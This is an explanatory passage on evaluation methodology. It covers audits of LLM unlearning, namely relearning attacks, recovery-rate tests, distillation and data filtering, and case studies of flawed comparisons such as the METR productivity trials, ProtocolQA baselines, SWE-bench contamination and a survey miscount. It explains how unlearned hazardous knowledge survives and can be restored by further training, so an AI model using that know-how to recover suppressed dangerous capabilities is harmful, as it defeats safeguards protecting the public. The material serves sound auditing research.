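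Later tests confirmed this. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of further training raised WMDP accuracy by 27 percentage points for a model unlearned with RMU and by 30 points for a model unlearned with a variant of RMU.

Further training can restore suppressed knowledge without teaching the model the subject again. In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues suppressed some models' biology knowledge with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. When they then trained these models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, the suppression quickly wore off.

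In other cases the critic may be right. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports a test on small models that classify images of handwritten digits. A model retrained without the forgotten images scored 0% on them. After the researchers refitted its last layer using images of every digit, it scored 95%, almost as high as the original model. The retrained model had no hidden knowledge of the forgotten images to recover, but features it had learned from other digits made them easy to learn. A high score after relearning therefore means little unless the auditor knows how a model without the knowledge would score after the same relearning.

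### The relearning comparison

Suppose a developer has tried to remove 500 facts, none of which helps anyone guess another. The auditor trains three models on 400 of them and tests the models on the other 100, using four-option questions. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 82% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 74% |
| Never had the knowledge | 26% | 32% |

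Before the further training, the unlearned model scores about as low on the test as the model that never had the knowledge. Afterwards, it scores 42 points higher than that model, with a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 55. Both models trained on the same 400 facts, which didn't include the test answers. The model that never had the knowledge gained 6 points, perhaps by getting used to the format. Most of the unlearned model's 47-point gain must therefore come from knowledge it still had, which the unlearning had hidden but not removed.

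The auditor can also estimate how much knowledge survived:

(74 − 32) ÷ (82 − 32) = 84%

The formula uses the scores after training because gains are hard to compare between models that start from different scores, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes. A model that goes from 60% to 74% gains only 14 points, but it ends up knowing as much as the unlearned model in the table.

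### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger (2024) developed this kind of test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They define a fact as removed if the model's parameters after unlearning would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, a model that has forgotten that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 would look the same if the founding year had been 1949. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the parameters and the answer is zero.

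Nobody can calculate this directly, so they estimated it by retraining. They used four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- questions from a general knowledge test
- WMDP questions, after removing any that overlapped
- randomly generated birthdays of invented people

The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, had learned the first three kinds of facts in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They then applied three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. For each set of facts, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

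The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Making the unlearning stronger didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy to 25% on material the model should have kept, retraining recovered much of the forgotten material.

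For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. For this set, Deeb and Roger also had a model without the knowledge, the Llama model before they taught it the birthdays. After the same retraining, it scored at most 31.2%.

That control makes the low recovery rates easier to interpret. If the original model scored about 98% on the birthdays, as it did in a related experiment, a model that never learned them would have a recovery rate of 32%. A rate below 35% therefore means almost nothing came back. If the original model scored 70% and a model that never learned the facts would score 31%, the same correction lowers the estimate of surviving knowledge only from 88% to about 78%.

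This contrast matters for TOFU because its facts also come from fine-tuning. A method that removes them may only hide what a model learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger are cautious about this conclusion because they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. Their result was also fragile, since retraining did recover the forgotten dates in an earlier version of that set, where a few names appeared twice with different birthdays.

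To check that their test could detect hidden knowledge, they built a model certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Its accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

Failing to recover facts is weaker evidence than recovering them, because if a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some might not reveal the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it is unsuitable for skills such as programming.

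Some newer methods hold up better when the model is trained again on forgotten material. Singh and colleagues trained models unlearned with JensUn on part of that material, and the models revealed little or none of the rest. The lack of a retrained model matters less here, because there is hardly any gain that reteaching might explain. The auditor should instead check that the model can still learn. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, some models seemed to resist relearning only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

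### Identical answers, different knowledge

Even an auditor who has a retrained model can miss hidden knowledge by comparing only outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. The bilingual model then met the usual retrained-model standard for having forgotten Korean.

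After a bilingual model was trained to copy an English-only model's outputs, both models were trained on Korean, and the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. An experiment in which models had to forget multiplication and division gave the same result. But a new model that started with random parameters and learned to copy the English-only model was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model itself. Copying outputs had therefore left knowledge of Korean in the bilingual model's old parameters.

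A developer can remove much of the hidden knowledge by unlearning a model and then training a fresh one to copy it. Lee and colleagues reduced the compute this takes by partly scrambling the old parameters instead of starting afresh. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

### Building the missing reference

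O'Brien and colleagues built a reference that audits of hazardous knowledge usually lack. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, all with the same design and on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For another, they used a strong filter that removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. For a third, they used a weaker filter in the final stage, which kept flagged documents that a classifier classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

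The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, but scored at chance when they had to judge each biology answer separately. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the unlearning methods in the comparison.

Filtering failed as a safeguard when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, whereas models with circuit breaking often failed to use the passage. No model withstood further training combined with a passage. A developer can't rely on filtering alone if users can connect the model to a search engine, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that those users could also search for themselves.

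This apparent failure is useful in an audit because a person who has never studied virology can still copy an answer from a page, and a model without that knowledge should be able to do the same. If an unlearned model can't, the developer has probably trained it to avoid the subject.

A filtered model is still an imperfect substitute for a retrained one. A keyword filter also discards harmless biology, so the reference may lack ordinary knowledge that the unlearned model has, and an auditor could mistake that knowledge for hidden hazardous knowledge. Hidden knowledge is easier to overlook if the filter misses hazardous passages, because the reference then learns from them too. Training one reference with a narrow filter and another with a broad one would show how much the verdict depends on the filter. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used such a pair to test another way of removing biology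 knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

### Filtering results from 2026

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The smaller-model baseline is useful here because it expresses lost knowledge in a unit that researchers can compare across methods.

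A model unlearned with RMU started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it needed 13 times less medical text than the token-filtered model to catch up with the unfiltered one. An auditor who looked only at the starting scores would have concluded that the RMU model had the least medical knowledge.

Slower relearning doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) show in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for gradient ascent, taking one step for every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model, while a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million, even though only the first had been exposed to medical text. Gradient ascent had made the model hard to teach. That resistance is valuable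 in an open-weight model, but it doesn't measure what the model knows.

Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million. The two studies used different models, filters and tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which probably improves quickly as it picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. An auditor who wants to know whether particular facts survived should therefore ask about those facts.

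Auditors can also try a test on a small model before using it on a large one. *Deletion You Can Check* recommends running every test on a true retrained model first. One membership inference test rejected such a model because its AUC was 0.257, far from the expected 0.5. The comparison texts were probably poorly chosen, since better-matched ones gave an AUC of 0.523. The auditor has to retrain a model only once, to validate the test, rather than for every audit.

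## Comparisons that misled evaluators

An auditor who tries a test on a truly retrained model knows what the result should be, so a faulty test is easy to spot. Most evaluators have no known answer to check against, and a faulty comparison can influence decisions before anyone notices. Some faults are specific to one kind of study, such as the refusals in RAND's trial or the broken models that passed TOFU's test, but the errors in these five cases could occur in almost any comparison.

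| Comparison | Error | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' own estimates of their speed with and without AI, 2025 | Perception | AI looks more helpful than it is |
| A second trial of programmers, 2025–26 | Vanished control arm | AI looks less helpful |
| Models and scientists on ProtocolQA, 2024 | Missing or mismatched baseline | Either way, depending on who gets the easier format |
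| New and old models on SWE-bench Verified, to 2026 | Contamination | New models look more improved |
| Anthropic staff's opinions of a model, 2026 | Miscounting | AI looks less capable |

### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial of 16 programmers. All were regular contributors to large open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug reports and feature requests, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

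The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and after the study they estimated that the cut had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

In the trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes by hand took about 119 minutes with AI. If the programmers remembered the 119 minutes correctly and still thought they had saved 20%, they must have believed the task would take about 149 minutes by hand (119 ÷ 0.8). They never did the same task both ways, so they had to guess how long it would take by hand. The trial relied on self-reported times too, but people can report how long they worked much more accurately than how long they would have worked without AI.

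The slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but it is much clearer that the programmers misjudged it. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They also warned that the result might not apply to other programmers or later models.

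A survey alone would have led evaluators to conclude that AI was saving these programmers a lot of time. Counting their output might not have helped, because AI can write longer code that does the same job, and programmers can split one change into several. Random assignment revealed the error, and a company could check its own staff surveys by randomly assigning a small share of tasks to be done with or without AI. Subtracting 39 points from every survey result could give wrong estimates, because people doing other work may misjudge AI's help by a different amount or in the other direction.

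### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported these estimates:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
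| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date, even for the kind of programmer in the first trial. Some later accounts get this wrong. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", although that estimate went from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup.

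METR doesn't trust the new estimates either, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

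Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% of the total time. If the programmer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving across the remaining seven is 7%.

An outside analysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks they held back were mostly of this kind, the trial missed some of the largest gains.

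The control arm also lost tasks after random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the benefit of AI. The main biases lower the estimates, but both intervals include zero, so chance could have made the benefit look larger than it was.

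METR discovered the problem by asking participants which tasks they were leaving out. A trial could measure it more precisely by having people list all their upcoming tasks before they choose which to submit, then comparing the submitted tasks with the rest. It should also report how many people declined to take part, and how many tasks people finished with and without AI.

The control arm is harder to fix. Researchers could give everyone the same fixed tasks, but those would be less like real work. They could assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but might make more of them refuse to join. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. Hazard trials that use a fixed baseline could have the same problem.

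Time per task may also be the wrong measure when AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart that they would never have spent a day making by hand. Counting this as a day saved would exaggerate the benefit. Between February and April 2026, METR therefore asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. The workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

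For comparison, an 18% cut in time makes someone about 1.2 times as fast. The survey relies on people's own estimates, which were far too optimistic in the first trial. The second trial probably underestimates the benefit. The true gain for these kinds of workers in early 2026 may well lie between the survey's estimate and the second trial's, but the studies covered different people and measured different things, so nobody can simply average their results.

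### One biology test in two formats

ProtocolQA is a set of questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that contain errors. In September 2024, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version as part of its evidence that o1-preview, its newest model, couldn't give novices meaningful help with laboratory work. OpenAI's chart showed a score of 74.5% for a near-final version of the model but no human score.

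Luca Righetti pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the final model had scored 81%. The test's creators had already published a score of about 79% for human experts with internet access. A model that does as well as experts on a test of laboratory troubleshooting hasn't clearly failed it, so the result couldn't support OpenAI's conclusion. The conclusion mattered because OpenAI's rules at the time required further safeguards before the release of a model that could help novices in this way.

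OpenAI later rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model had to write its own answer. The old human score no longer applied, so OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs take the new version. Their median score was 42%, according to OpenAI's January 2025 system card for o3-mini. The released version of o3-mini scored 23%, and o1-preview scored about the same.

| Format | o1-preview | Human experts | Difference |
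|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 81% | about 79% | +2 points |
| Written answers | about 23% | 42% | −19 points |

Mixing the rows would give misleading results. The model would appear 56 points behind the experts if its written-answer score were compared with their multiple-choice score, and 39 points ahead if its multiple-choice score were compared with their written-answer score. OpenAI avoided this mistake by collecting a new human score, which it used in both the *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025). The best models in those two reports still scored below the median expert.

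Even when the model and the experts take the same version of the test, their relative performance depends on which version it is. Removing the answer options lowered o1-preview's score by about 58 points and the experts' by about 37, so the options seem to have helped the model more. (Different experts took the two versions, which may explain part of this difference.) A novice in a laboratory doesn't get a list of possible answers, so the written version is the better guide to how much help a model can give. OpenAI's conclusion about o1-preview may therefore have been right, although the evidence it published at the time didn't support it.

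Righetti found a similar gap in a second test, on unwritten laboratory know-how. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 69.1%, and OpenAI again gave no human score. OpenAI later reported that 63% would put someone at the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs. If the test hadn't changed in the meantime, o1-preview had already outscored about four in five of those experts.

On a third test, o1-preview scored 39.4% and experts about 60%, but only the experts had specialised DNA software. This comparison may be less unfair than it looks, because the US AI Safety Institute found no clear improvement when it gave models such software.

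A reviewer can catch these problems by asking for every model score to be paired with a human score obtained in the same format and with the same tools.

### A coding test with leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model gets the code and a description of the problem, then writes a fix. The fix succeeds if it passes tests that the model can't see. AI companies routinely used the results to compare new models with old ones, and the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months.

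OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults, usually because the tests rejected correct fixes. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned.

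OpenAI also checked whether models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 ask versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks in the strongest cases.

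The two faults made each other worse. About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are faulty. If models can't solve these without inside information, a model that lacks it can score at most about 84%, only 3 points above the record. A model near that ceiling can gain little from better programming, but it can still raise its score by remembering the name of a function.

OpenAI first noticed the leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise in the record. Earlier models may have remembered some of the same answers, so the rise was not necessarily all due to memory. OpenAI showed that models had seen parts of the test, but it didn't measure how many points each model gained as a result.

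Like unequal elicitation, leaked answers distort a comparison mainly when one model has seen more of them than the other. Newer models have often trained on more recent text, which may include more copies and discussions of the test, so their measured lead over older models is probably too large. Faulty tests alone would instead hide real differences between models, because they reject correct work from all of them.

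Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed. It had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, below the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold and raised its token limits, which significantly improved the results, so its scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

An evaluator can check for contamination by giving the old and new models unpublished problems of the same kind. If the new model's lead shrinks, part of the original lead probably came from leaked answers. Engineers should also examine problems that strong models keep failing, because the test may be faulty. OpenAI recommends a different test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks.

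Models that can browse the web may find leaked answers during the test. OpenAI measured this when it tested deep research, a model that searches the internet, on published hacking challenges. When it removed every attempt in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. After this filtering, the model did no better with browsing than without it, allowing for noise. An evaluator who compared the unfiltered scores with those of an older model that couldn't browse would have mistaken some of the copied answers for hacking skill.

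### A missing answer counted as "no"

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative in its summary of the survey.

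Suppose a company asks 12 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Eleven say no and one leaves the question blank. If the company reports that none of the 12 said yes, readers will assume that all 12 said no. If the twelfth employee privately thought the model could do the job, the true count is one in 12, which is a large difference for a claim that depends on the count being zero.

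Even a correct count from so few people would leave a lot of uncertainty. METR was more concerned about the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options than about the miscount. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but Anthropic's staff might have erred in either direction.

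METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Every employee could then correctly answer that the model can't replace a researcher, even though it was already making research much faster.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. The tests are stronger evidence than the absence of reports, since a company that automated its research might not announce it. An updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which takes account of changes Anthropic was expected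 to make, still finds that Anthropic's report doesn't adequately support its conclusion.

A company can prevent this kind of miscount by publishing, for every question, how many people it asked, how many gave each answer, and how many didn't answer. It can then calculate the result twice, counting every missing answer first as a yes and then as a no. If the two results would lead to different decisions, the company should follow up with the people who didn't answer.
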